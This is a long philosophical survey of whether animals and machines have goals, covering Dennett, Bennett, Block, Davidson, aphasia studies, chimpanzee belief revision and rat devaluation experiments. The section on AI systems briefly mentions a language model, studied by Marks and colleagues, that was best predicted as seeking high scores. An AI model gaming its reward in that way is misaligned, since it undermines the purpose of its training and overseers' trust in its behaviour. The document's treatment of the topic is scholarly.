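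On this account, a creature can have goals long before it can know or judge them, and knowing them matters because it makes the creature answerable for what it does. But the consciousness in question is self-consciousness. Dennett said he had explained the earlier conditions without appealing to consciousness of any kind. That is a reason to think the explanation does not need it, but someone who believes that wanting involves feeling will say he has not explained wanting.

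### The tower of creatures

The intentional stance reveals little about what goes on inside a creature. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) described four kinds of creature that differ in how they find out what works, and arranged them as the floors of a tower. On each floor, something produces a range of possibilities and something else tests them.

Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor, and their genes fix their behaviour. Mutation produces variety, and natural selection removes whatever does badly. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, learn by the law of effect, trying different actions and repeating those that bring a reward. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test some actions inwardly first, so they need information about the world in a form that lets them reject a bad option without trying it. Gregorian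 creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have designed, including words. Gregory observed that making a pair of scissors takes intelligence, and that the scissors then make whoever uses them more capable.

The wanderer belongs on the ground floor if it inherits its rule for when to move and stop, and cannot learn. If food strengthens whatever it did just before eating, it is a Skinnerian creature. Suppose its usual tunnel is blocked and there are two ramps, one ending in a long drop. A Skinnerian wanderer may have to try both, and may not survive. A Popperian route-finder could reject the dangerous ramp before trying it.

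A Skinnerian creature can still be an intentional system. By saying that the trained wanderer wants food and knows where to find it, we can predict that it will go straight to the dish. But if it has only a habit, it will keep going there once it no longer wants the food, and our description will wrongly predict that it stops. On Dennett's account, we can therefore distinguish a habit from a goal-directed action by how far such predictions hold.

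Unusual situations can also expose the limits of inherited behaviour. Beavers hate the sound of running water and will look for anything that stops it. When the researcher Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered them with mud. Quiet is a marker in Hill and his colleagues' sense because it normally indicates that a dam is not leaking. An observer who thought the beavers were trying to hold back water would have made the wrong prediction.

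Dennett compared such behaviour to a spy operation in which each spy knows only enough to do their own part. People more often work like a commando team, in which everyone knows the whole plan and can improvise if something goes wrong. A child could copy a weaverbird's nest with the same movements in the same order, but would probably cope better than the bird if the right grass ran out.

### What language adds

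Dennett thought that creatures without language can have goals, but that language changes which goals a creature can have. He asked in *True Believers* how anyone could come to want a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy without words. Language can also make desires more precise. Someone who asks for baked beans does not usually have a number of beans in mind, but people often have to say what they want in order to get it, and once they have said it, they may want exactly that. Dennett concluded that desires we can put into sentences are a special case and a poor model for the rest.

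Dennett also found it plausible that people need words to keep long projects going, because they use them to remind and encourage themselves. The psychologist Merlin Donald disagreed, citing a monk known as Brother John. During epileptic seizures that lasted minutes or hours, Brother John could neither understand nor produce words, even in his head, but he could still follow events and operate a tape recorder. Dennett replied that Brother John had learned such skills with the help of language. He compared thinking without words to barefoot water-skiing, which may be possible only briefly and after preparation with skis. This is a fair reason not to treat Brother John as a creature without language, but it doesn't show that a project lasting minutes or hours needs words while it is going on.

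Language also lets people examine their mistakes and have others correct them. Chimpanzees may be good at working out what other chimpanzees will do, but they never discuss their predictions with each other. Dennett saw science as the most deliberate way of examining and correcting mistakes.

### Gaps in the tower

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, argued that Dennett's tower leaves out a common way of learning. Many animals can learn without trial and error that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. He called them Humean creatures. A review of learning in invertebrates suggests that animals that learn from reward can also learn in this way, whereas others, such as spiders, have been shown only to link events. The evidence is incomplete, because researchers may not have found the right test or may not have published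 a failure, but it suggests that Humean creatures belong between the Darwinian and Skinnerian floors.

He thinks the tower turns into a network above the Skinnerian floor. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects, stingrays and tortoises can imitate, and some animals make mental maps. Another ability is understanding causes. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Humean creature may learn to expect fruit when it is windy. A Skinnerian creature can learn to shake the branch, but only after happening to do so once. A creature that understands causes could work out that it can bring down the fruit by shaking the branch. In an experiment with a similar structure, two-year-old children worked out what to do, but New Caledonian crows did not.

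Godfrey-Smith also thinks that Dennett sometimes makes it too easy for a creature to count as Popperian. Dennett suggested in places that a creature only needs to use information to narrow down which new actions it tries. An animal could do that simply by having learned to avoid a certain smell. To test an action inwardly, it must assess what the action would lead to. This stricter definition is better if the Popperian floor is meant to mark where behaviour becomes goal-directed in the narrow sense.

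Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, pointed out that Dennett had not explained how Skinnerian creatures could have evolved into Popperian ones. She also asked how the inner test could choose between options if there is no little judge in the animal's head, since the animal's senses can show whether a prediction was right only after it acts.

In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) admitted that he had skimped on this step and called his four kinds of creature caricatures. He suggested that the simplest Popperian creatures rank their options by immediate attraction or aversion. A rat that falls ill after eating a food can learn from that one experience to avoid the food's taste or smell. Dennett placed such a rat between the two floors, because its reaction performs some of the functions of a model of the world, but the rat is easy to fool.

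This is a plausible first step, and it does not need a judge. But on Godfrey-Smith's stricter definition, the rat is not yet Popperian, because an aversion to a smell is not an assessment of what eating the food would do. Dennett did not say whether the reactions have to be felt. If they do, experience may be part of how some animals come to pursue goals, even though his definition of a goal does not mention it.

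Clatterbuck raised a similar problem about words. Dennett thought words helped produce the human ability to understand abstract relations, but she objected that people could not attach a word to a relation unless they could already pick it out. Dennett answered that understanding is gradual and results from using words. As Clatterbuck had noted, someone can benefit from saying "hammer" to a carpenter while knowing very little about hammers. His answer explains how speakers could begin with little understanding, but not how they first became able to notice the relations. Either way, the problem concerns how human thought began, and Dennett had attributed the first goals to things much simpler than humans.

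### Does a thermostat want anything?

Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance even to a thermostat. We can say that it believes the room is too cold, wants the room to be warmer and so turns on the boiler. In *True Believers* he conceded that this description credits the thermostat with too much, since it has no concept of heat or a boiler. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment.

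He then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and it becomes more natural to say that its inner states are about heat and this particular room. Dennett thought there was "no magic moment" at which it would begin to represent the world. In his view, we first find that the stance works and then interpret some of the inner states as representations because of what they do, rather than finding representations first and ascribing beliefs afterwards.

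Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who sympathised with Dennett's approach, thought that it ascribed goals to too many things. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he proposed a test that he called the unity condition: we should not ascribe a goal if a single mechanism produces all the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain. For example, a thermostat might keep a room at about 68 degrees by closing a switch at 66 and opening it at 70. The switch mechanism accounts for all of this behaviour, so the thermostat fails the test.

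Unlike a thermostat, an animal looking for food may run, dig, climb or keep still, and it may respond to a smell, a sound or something it sees. No single physical description covers all these cases and excludes everything else the animal does. But in each case, the animal had evidence that some action would bring it food, and it took that action. Ascribing a goal to the animal lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". Bennett allowed for degrees between the animal and the thermostat, but thought the thermostat was too simple to count as having a goal.

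His test requires neither consciousness nor language. It counts the route-finder as having a goal and excludes the wanderer, at least if hunger simply starts its random movements and food stops them. It would also exclude a chameleon's fly-catching if a simple link connected the fly's position to the tongue's movement. Bennett thought most people who discovered such a link would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

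Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its goals when a scientist discovered how it worked. Bennett answered that the test was whether a single mechanism existed, not whether anyone knew about it. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. Bennett agreed that it could if it responded to many different signs of a fly. If one kind of signal always triggered one kind of movement, he saw no reason to say that the creature wanted anything.

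Bennett noted in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) that Dennett sometimes seemed to accept the test. Dennett had said in 1988 that finding a very simple mechanical explanation counts against a more elaborate account in terms of beliefs and desires. Their remaining disagreement about thermostats may be small. Dennett called a thermostat an uninteresting intentional system, and Bennett said it was not a genuine one. Bennett's wording is clearer because it explains what ascribing a goal adds.

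But Bennett's test doesn't separate goals from habits. Suppose an animal had a hundred separate habits, each learned because it led to food. It would respond to different signals with different movements, united only by their connection with food. It therefore seems to pass, even if it would keep all of these habits after it had stopped wanting food. Bennett even allowed in theory for an animal whose responses were all rigid and inherited, provided they had evolved because they brought food. His test is therefore better at ruling out thermostats than at identifying goal-directed behaviour in the narrow sense.

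### People who reason badly

Dennett's strategy assumes that the agent is rational, but people often aren't. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s) gives the example of a boy who hands over the wrong change at a lemonade stand, a mistake that a perfectly rational agent could not make. We assume that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat us.

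The same problem affects goals. One of Dennett's rules was to ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have. Stich described a man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives but wants it so badly that he buys a bar and eats it. On a strict reading of the rule, he could not have wanted the chocolate.

Dennett read the rule less strictly. He said that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise the assumption when it proves wrong. Ascribing a harmful desire requires a special explanation, which the man's love of chocolate could supply. Some cases of irrationality may be so confused that there is no fact about what the person believes or wants. This account handles the chocolate case well enough, but it is less helpful with the boy, who is not confused about what he wants and makes an ordinary mistake. We predict such mistakes because we know how children learn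 arithmetic, so our predictions cannot rest on the assumption of rationality alone.

Dennett also argued that evolution makes creatures largely rational. Stich replied that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids every similar food may have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it is less likely to poison itself.

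Stich thought that much of Dennett's view could be kept without the ideal of rationality. That seems right for goals. To predict what someone will do, we need to know their goal and how they are likely to pursue it, including the mistakes they are likely to make. But without the ideal, the stance would be harder to apply to unfamiliar creatures, whose typical mistakes we would not know.

### A machine that looks everything up

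On Dennett's account, two things that behave alike have the same goals, even if they work differently inside. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that poses a problem for this view. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could talk as sensibly as a person, but all it does is look things up. Block concluded that it had no intelligence of its own, and that intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

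We can imagine a chess machine that picks its moves from a table listing a good move for every position. If we took the intentional stance toward it, we would predict that it will protect its queen and try for checkmate, and we would usually be right. But the machine never compares moves, and nothing in it represents checkmate as an outcome to bring about.

One reply is that nobody could build such machines. If a person spoke 20 times and had only 100 sensible things to say each time, Block's table would have to cover 10^40 conversations. Dennett made a related point about brains in *True Believers*. Small increases in what a system can do tend to require enormous increases in its complexity, so a brain of limited size must represent things very efficiently. If the stance works well on a real creature with varied behaviour, that is therefore good evidence that the creature is not just consulting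 a table.

That is a good defence of using the stance to find out which things have goals. It does not answer Block if the claim is that having a goal is just being predictable in this way, because his objection requires only a conceivable machine. Bennett's test doesn't clearly help either, since the entries in the chess table have nothing simpler in common than being good moves.

Dennett's defenders could say that the chess machine does have the goal of winning. This is reasonable in the broad sense of having a goal, since the machine tends to reach checkmate from many positions and whatever its opponent does, but not in the narrow sense, since no representation of winning produces its moves. One could also say that the goal belongs to the programmers, who chose each entry because it would help the machine win. A thing's goals would then depend partly on its history, which is not part of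 Dennett's test of prediction.

### The stance and AI systems

Researchers in artificial intelligence used this way of thinking from early on. In 1979 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, discussed how to ascribe beliefs to machines as simple as thermostats. Dennett borrowed McCarthy's comparison with coded messages. A short message may have several possible solutions, but a longer one is less likely to have two quite different solutions. Similarly, the more varied a system's behaviour, the fewer sets of beliefs and desires will account for it.

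In 1976, Dennett denied that people who typed commands in the programming language Fortran were really communicating with the computer, because their success did not depend on its recognising their intentions. He added that this might change. A chatbot built on a language model behaves much more like a partner in conversation when it answers the question someone meant to ask rather than the one they typed. On Dennett's account, the issue is whether we predict its replies better by supposing that it recognises what people intend.

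In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question of goals through interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's. On these views, a system's beliefs and desires are those that best make sense of its behaviour. One might say that a chatbot wants to predict the next word, because that is how its training began, or that it wants to help the user. These interpretations can lead to different expectations. If a user writes a badly spelled question, a system that was only trying to continue the text might produce more bad spelling, while one trying to help would answer the question.

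Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical, arguing in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed an AI system is, either by watching its behaviour or by examining its internal states. Dennett would agree that goals are visible only to someone who takes the intentional stance. But he denied that they are in the eye of the beholder, because how well a prediction succeeds is an objective matter. If two descriptions of a system's goals work equally well, we cannot choose between them by measurement, but both may still be much better than a third. For example, we can predict more of what Marks and colleagues' language model did by supposing that it was seeking high scores than by listing the habits it had practised.

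## Language as a condition, from 1972

Dennett thought that a creature can have goals without language, but that language changes which goals it can have. Anyone who believes that a goal requires thoughts, and that thoughts require words, will think he was wrong to attribute goals to animals that lack language.

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm found a gap in that reasoning. In *Thoughtless Brutes* (1972), he described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this, puts its paws on the oak and barks at the branches. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, but not that it has the thought that the cat is up the oak. People, too, can think something without having the thought that it is so. A woman who reaches into her bag for her keys thinks they are there, even if nothing about keys has crossed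 her mind. Malcolm held that having thoughts requires language, so he denied that animals have them, but he did not deny that animals think.

On this view, the dog can have a goal without having any thoughts. It wants to catch the cat and thinks the cat is up the oak, so it doesn't bark at the maple. Pompe-Alama, in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, tentatively suggests that we overrate the role of language because we are preoccupied with how we experience having thoughts. But Malcolm relied on how we naturally talk, and we may talk loosely about dogs.

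### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson agreed that it is easy to credit Malcolm's dog with a belief, though in his retelling it has chased a squirrel. He also saw why people suspect such talk of anthropomorphism, and he remarked that philosophers had mostly taken sides on the question without arguing for them. Davidson (1975), in *Thought and Talk*, argued that a creature has thoughts only if it can interpret the speech of another. He used "thought" more broadly than Malcolm, to cover believing, wanting, intending, hoping and fearing. He developed the argument in *Rational Animals* (1982). Together the two papers give four premises:

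1. A creature has desires or intentions only if it also has beliefs.
2. It has any particular belief only if it has many other beliefs connected with it.
3. It has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which shows itself in surprise.
4. It has the concept of belief only if it can interpret speech.

It follows that only a creature that can interpret speech wants or intends anything. Davidson held that speech and thought depend on each other, not that speech is more basic. He also allowed that people can have thoughts they cannot find words for.

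Davidson, like Dennett, held that desires and beliefs explain actions only together, so desires need beliefs. Beliefs need other beliefs to fix what they are about. To believe that a gun is loaded, or even to wonder whether it is, someone must believe that a gun is a weapon, that it is a fairly lasting physical object, and so on. He thought there had to be a great many of these further beliefs, though there was no definite list of them.

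Davidson used surprise to explain why a believer needs the concept of belief. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, empty the pocket and find no coin. He held that you are surprised only if you notice a contrast between what you believed before and what you believe now, and noticing this contrast means having a belief about a belief.

Davidson argued that interpreting other people's speech is the only way a creature could acquire the distinction between what is true and what someone takes to be true. Whether a woman accepts the sentence "It is raining" depends both on what she takes the words to mean and on what she believes about the weather. An interpreter who knows neither has to assume that she is mostly right, and work out what her sentences mean from the circumstances in which she accepts them. If she occasionally accepts this sentence when it is dry, the interpreter has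 to count that as a mistake, and so has to distinguish what she takes to be true from what is true.

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs what she calls Davidson's Master Argument without the premise about networks of belief, and the conclusion still follows. The argument depends mostly on the claim that believers need the concept of belief. Without that claim, Davidson would have shown only that creatures without language cannot think about beliefs. Some defenders of animal minds accept this weaker conclusion. José Luis Bermúdez, for example, argued in *Thinking without Words* (2003) that animals can think about the world but that thinking about thoughts requires language.

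The conclusion concerns desires and intentions, so it applies to goals only if having a goal means wanting or intending something. In the broad sense of "goal-directed", having a goal doesn't require either, since a torpedo can be directed at a ship without wanting anything. In the narrow sense the answer is less clear. Davidson could have accepted that rats act on representations of outcomes and still denied that these amount to beliefs and desires. The rat would then still have goals, and he and the experimenters would disagree only about what to call those representations.

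### How exact a belief has to be

Russell would have rejected the claim that desires need beliefs, since on his theory hunger can set an animal moving before it has any idea what will satisfy it. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, describes how in everyday psychology only some desires depend on beliefs. Going without food produces a desire for food. But a dog that wants to eat and believes there is a meaty bone in a particular place may then want to go there, and this further desire depends on the belief.

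Davidson's best reason for linking desire to belief is that without beliefs it is hard to say what a desire is for. If we offer a man an apple and a pear and he takes the apple, he may prefer apples, red things, whatever is on his left, or whatever he thinks cost more. Davidson acknowledged that we can narrow this down by swapping the fruit around and offering it again, but he thought we would still have trouble telling when the man regards two options as the same. Experimenters can make the same kind of swaps with a rat, so this difficulty is no reason to deny that the rat prefers one thing to another.

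Davidson raised a similar doubt about what animals believe. We say a dog knows that its master is home. If the master is Mr Smith, who is also the president of a bank, does the dog know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is? Davidson could make no real sense of these questions. Stich had the same worry about a dog's beliefs about a bone, because a dog knows nothing about skeletons and may not have our concept of a bone.

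In *Animal Minds*, Glock argues against what he calls "lingualism", the view that creatures without language lack beliefs, desires and intentions. Both Glock and Bermúdez think animals can have simpler or coarser thoughts than ours. The dog may have no view about banks, but it can expect this man at the door and not the postman, and it can be wrong about which of them is there. "Its master" is our description of the person the dog expects.

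Davidson admitted that the example of Mr Smith isn't an argument. It shows that when a creature can't speak, we lack the evidence for the fine distinctions we usually make, so many different descriptions of the dog's mind may fit its behaviour equally well. The same difficulty arises with people. Davidson asked whether some ancient people really believed the earth was flat, given that they believed almost nothing else that we believe about the earth. Most of us would still say that they did, and that they were wrong.

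Coarse content seems to be enough for a goal. The dog at the oak may have no view on whether the cat is someone's pet, but it is trying to catch that cat, and it has failed if the cat gets away.

### Surprise without a concept of belief

Roskies challenges Davidson's use of surprise by citing experiments that Karen Wynn published in 1992 with infants as young as five months. Wynn showed an infant a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. She lowered the screen to reveal either two toys or only one. The infants, who were more than a year away from having much language, looked longer when there was only one. Monkeys also look longer at results that conflict with what they have just seen.

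Roskies concludes that infants and monkeys understand that the world can differ from how they take it to be, which would mean that this understanding doesn't require language. This may overestimate them. An infant could keep an image of two toys, compare it with the single toy in front of her and replace the image, without thinking that the old one was wrong. If so, surprise requires only a failed expectation, and Davidson can't use it to show that believers have the concept of belief. He could reserve the word "surprise" for creatures that notice their beliefs were false, but he would then need another reason to think that every believer can be surprised.

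Psychologists often test for the concept of belief with a story in which someone puts an object away and leaves the room, and another person moves it. A child who expects the first person to look in the old place understands that people can believe something false. Children usually fail the traditional version of this test until they are about four. Yet children of two or three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they believe what they say. Some later experiments, which measured how long infants looked at events, suggested that infants understand false beliefs before they can speak. Roskies points out that Davidson's argument fails either way, because if children acquire the concept at four, they have beliefs without it, and if they acquire it in infancy, they have it without language. Other researchers have had trouble repeating some of the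 infant results, so the first possibility is safer to rely on.

Davidson could reply that he never had such a demanding test in mind, and Roskies finds no sign in his writings that he did. He needed only the idea that one can be mistaken. But in requiring even this, he seems to confuse having a belief with thinking about it. The woman with her hand in her bag believes her keys are there, and the belief guides her hand whether or not she considers that she might be wrong. Roskies adds that a creature presumably has to be able to have beliefs before it can have beliefs about them. Davidson would have disagreed, since he thought the two abilities arrive together, but surprise doesn't show that they do.

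### Whose mistake it is

Davidson's best answer is that a belief must be something its owner can get wrong, and that in simple creatures only the observer distinguishes correct from mistaken. Murphy, in the teaching notes *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with the hammer orchid, part of whose flower resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and so spread its pollen. The wasp has made a mistake if it was trying to produce offspring, but not if it was only trying to copulate, and Murphy sees nothing in the wasp that would settle which it was trying to do. By contrast, a man who embraced a plant shaped like a woman might have been deceived, known it was a plant or been too drunk to care, and there are real differences in him between these cases.

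This is persuasive about the wasp, but the problem may be that the wasp is inflexible, not that it has no language. If the cat miaowed from the maple, Malcolm's dog would presumably leave the oak and run across. It would then be treating the oak as the wrong place by its own standard, the cat's location. Davidson would say that the dog had changed its behaviour without realising it had been wrong. That is probably true, but the question remains why having a belief should require realising that it can be false.

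Davidson's further answer concerns what a belief is about. The dog's barking has many causes, including the cat, the cat's smell and the pattern of light in the dog's eyes. He thought that nothing settles which of these the dog has a belief about unless a second creature responds to the same thing and each responds to the other's response. He called this triangulation, because the object of thought lies where the two lines of response meet.

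Murphy explains triangulation with two monkeys that scream and climb a tree whenever they see a lion. Each learns to climb when the other screams. One evening, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can then observe a response that doesn't fit the situation. A monkey living alone could make the same error and suffer for it, but on Davidson's view could never recognize it as an error.

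The example counts against the need for language, since the monkeys only scream. Roskies makes the same objection more generally, asking why two creatures could not triangulate by acting together instead of talking. She also doubts that triangulation could give a creature its first idea of an objective world, because it would already have to see the other creature as part of that world. And an animal may not need company for its beliefs to be about something definite. Even if Bennett's hunting animal hunts alone, the varied ways it goes after food are a good reason to say that its behaviour concerns food and not any particular smell.

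*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces many of Davidson's conclusions about belief to one method, asking what someone would need to interpret a stranger from scratch. The paper questions how well he justified this starting point. The method assumes that an interpreter could discover whatever is true about a mind. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept everything Davidson wrote about the evidence for beliefs and still think that a creature nobody could interpret might have beliefs.

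### Goals as a condition of speech

*Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (Montefiore and Noble, 1989) brought together three scientists and three philosophers to debate goal-directed and intentional behaviour. David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, questioned whether science needs the concept of a goal. The philosopher Alan Montefiore argued that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without that concept.

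If he was right, language cannot be what first gives a creature goals. Someone who says "The candle is out" to warn a friend on the stairs is trying to get the friend to be careful, while a parrot that makes the same sounds without that purpose has not warned anybody. Trying to persuade others that there are no goals would also be self-defeating, because persuading them would itself be a goal.

The book grew out of seminars at Balliol College, Oxford. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, the physiologist Noble (2022) recalls that he mostly sided with Montefiore, while the philosopher Kathy Wilkes mostly sided with McFarland. As Noble understood him, McFarland regarded intentions as feelings that need not influence what we do. Wilkes observed that ascribing an intention to someone usually doesn't commit us to the existence of a corresponding physical state. Montefiore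 could accept her point, since speech might require speakers to have purposes without requiring each purpose to match a brain state.

Davidson could accept much of this too, since *Thought and Talk* opens by observing that speakers must have intentions about their words. Like Dennett's argument from Grice, Montefiore's claim therefore does not refute Davidson's view. It also does not show that animals have goals, because something required for speech might be found only in speakers.

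Davidson's position is hard to fit to the way children develop. If a child can't intend anything before she can interpret speech, and can't speak without intending something, then the two abilities must develop together from something that is neither. Davidson later accepted that thought emerges gradually, and said that we lack a good vocabulary for the stages in between. But we can describe those stages easily enough in terms of goals. For example, a baby who cannot yet talk pulls a blanket towards her to reach the toy on it. Psychologists have since tested whether young children's actions depend on how much they currently value the outcome.

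### People who have lost language

Severe aphasia, often caused by a stroke, can leave a person almost unable to produce or understand language. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed research on people with this condition. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems, reason about causes and find their way around, which takes planning. The review also covers brain scans of healthy people, in which the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little when the same people do sums or solve puzzles.

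In a 2005 study, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with extensive damage around the language regions of the left hemisphere. All three had severe difficulty with grammar, but they could do basic arithmetic and solve problems with brackets, where the steps must be done in the right order. In 2000, Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with similar difficulties who did well on tests of causal reasoning and of understanding what other people believe. The samples are very small, but even one clear case shows that an adult can reason without a working command of grammar.

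Such cases refute the idea that thinking is silent speech. Davidson never held that idea, which he described in *Thought and Talk* as a comfort for a crude sort of behaviourist. He claimed that thinkers must be able to interpret speech. If he meant that they must currently have this ability, a person who has lost almost all comprehension of language but still solves problems and pursues plans is a serious counterexample.

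He could reply that these people learned to interpret others before their illness and have kept the concept of belief. Dennett made a similar reply about Brother John, the monk whose seizures left him without words. The reply is consistent with the evidence, since everyone in these studies had once had language. But it means that a mind can go on having beliefs and goals after losing the ability that was supposed to make them possible. Language would then be a means of acquiring thoughts, which leaves open whether other creatures acquire them in another way.

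### Chimpanzees that change their minds

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested how chimpanzees, which have no language, respond to conflicting evidence about where food is. The chimpanzees lived at a sanctuary in Uganda. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence* (2025) describes the procedure for the first two experiments. In the first, a chimpanzee heard something rattle in one box and chose a box, then saw food through a glass pane in another box and chose again. On other trials it got the same evidence in the opposite order. In the second experiment, rattling was the stronger evidence and traces of food beside a box were the weaker.

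Fifteen chimpanzees took part in these two experiments, according to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary of the research. They switched boxes significantly more often when the weaker evidence had come first (p < 0.001 in both experiments). Rattling was the weaker evidence in one experiment and the stronger in the other, so the chimpanzees can't simply have ranked sights above sounds. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that rational choices were two or three times as common as irrational ones across all five experiments.

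ScienceAlert describes two further tests. In one, the experimenters took away the box with the strong evidence, and the chimpanzees mostly chose a box with weak evidence over a box with none. In the other, the chimpanzees heard either the same piece of food rattle twice or one piece rattle and then a second piece drop in. They were more impressed by the second piece than by the repeated rattle.

The last experiment matters most for Davidson because it undercut the chimpanzees' evidence for one box without giving them new evidence for the other. Twenty-two chimpanzees took part. Some chose a box because they could see what looked like an apple through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen, which left the original evidence intact. In a version with sound, the chimpanzees chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter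 then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. They switched boxes more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf (p < 0.001), and the effect was about the same in both versions.

Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*). Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) explain why philosophers might agree in *Nonverbal Rationality?*. They argue that a creature responding to undercut evidence has to recognise something as its evidence and judge that it may be misleading. If chimpanzees do this, they have something close to the idea of being mistaken, and Davidson was wrong to think that this idea requires language.

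A simpler explanation, though, is that a chimpanzee that sees the stone may conclude that the stone made the noise, and so no longer expect food in that box. This requires thinking about stones, noises and boxes, but not about evidence or beliefs, so the experiment doesn't prove that chimpanzees have the concept of belief. But even on this explanation, a chimpanzee has an inner state that represents where the food is, changes it for good reasons and acts on it. Denying that this state is a belief because the chimpanzee doesn't also think about it looks like a decision about how to use the word "belief".

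Chimpanzees also act as if their guesses might be wrong. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let them choose one of two cups and then offered to exchange it for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not seen which cup the food went into. Davidson's "possibility of being mistaken" would lead us to expect such caution, although an animal could also show it simply because it expected food less strongly.

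One finding fits Davidson's emphasis on other people fairly well. O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, had apes and children choose the larger of two rewards in boxes with windows. As *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes, the experimenters then turned the boxes, and lenses in the other windows sometimes changed how large the rewards looked. When the new view conflicted with their choice, apes and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. When a partner disagreed, however, even the three-year-olds checked, while the chimpanzees took no notice. Young children may therefore learn to doubt themselves through disagreement, much as Davidson supposed, although the chimpanzees seem to have learned this without it.

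A newer experiment suggests that chimpanzees sometimes take others into account. In *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, 22 chimpanzees chose a box and then watched a competitor choose the other one. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), so it needs repeating.

It is not yet clear how far beyond apes these abilities extend. Blakey and colleagues tested 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs with two human informants. One always indicated where a reward was, while the other was right only half the time. No group followed the reliable informant more than the unreliable one. All three groups became less willing to follow either informant in later trials, which may mean they had become uncertain in general. These results are no reason to deny that dogs and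 pigs have beliefs, since nobody would deny that two-year-olds have beliefs on the same evidence.

Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds and did not take part in the chimpanzee research, told Scientific American that it is unclear how animals without language could represent the propositions that make up human beliefs. They may think mainly in pictures. That would limit what they can think about, but a picture of an apple in the left-hand box can still be wrong and can still guide an animal's reach. The chimpanzee experiments changed only what the animals had reason to expect, and the food was always worth having, so they leave open whether a chimpanzee reaches for a box because it wants the apple inside or because reaching for boxes has brought it food before.

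## Tests that separate goals from habits, from 1981

We can't tell whether a chimpanzee wants an apple by watching it get one, because an animal that wants food and an animal with a well-rewarded habit both keep doing what has brought them food. But the two should behave differently if the food becomes worthless to them before they can find out what their action now brings. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) tested this with rats.

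### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets (Perez and Dickinson, 2019, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*). The experimenters then took the lever away and made each rat feel sick after eating one of the foods, until it refused that food. In the experimental group this was the food the rat had pressed for, and in the control group it was the free food. Finally, they put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food.

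The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats, which had come to dislike the free food. Every rat had learned to press for food, had been ill and now disliked one of the foods, so none of this explains the difference. Adams and Dickinson got the same result in a second experiment, in which the two foods alternated within each session instead of coming on separate days. In later tests they confirmed that the two groups' dislikes were about equally strong.

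The law of effect does not predict this. Each pellet should have strengthened the connection between the box and pressing, and the illness should not have weakened it, since there was no lever to press at the time. The rats must have learned that pressing produced that particular food, and combined this with what they later learned about the food. Tolman's latent-learning experiment had suggested that rats can store knowledge until food gives them a reason to use it, and here the rats used their knowledge to stop working for food they no longer wanted.

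The rats did not stop pressing the lever completely. Dickinson suspected that the remaining pressing was habit. In the model he and Perez later proposed, habit and goal-directed control add together to produce a single rate of pressing. The test can therefore show that a goal partly controls an action, but it can't rule out other influences.

### The wanderer and the route-finder at the lever

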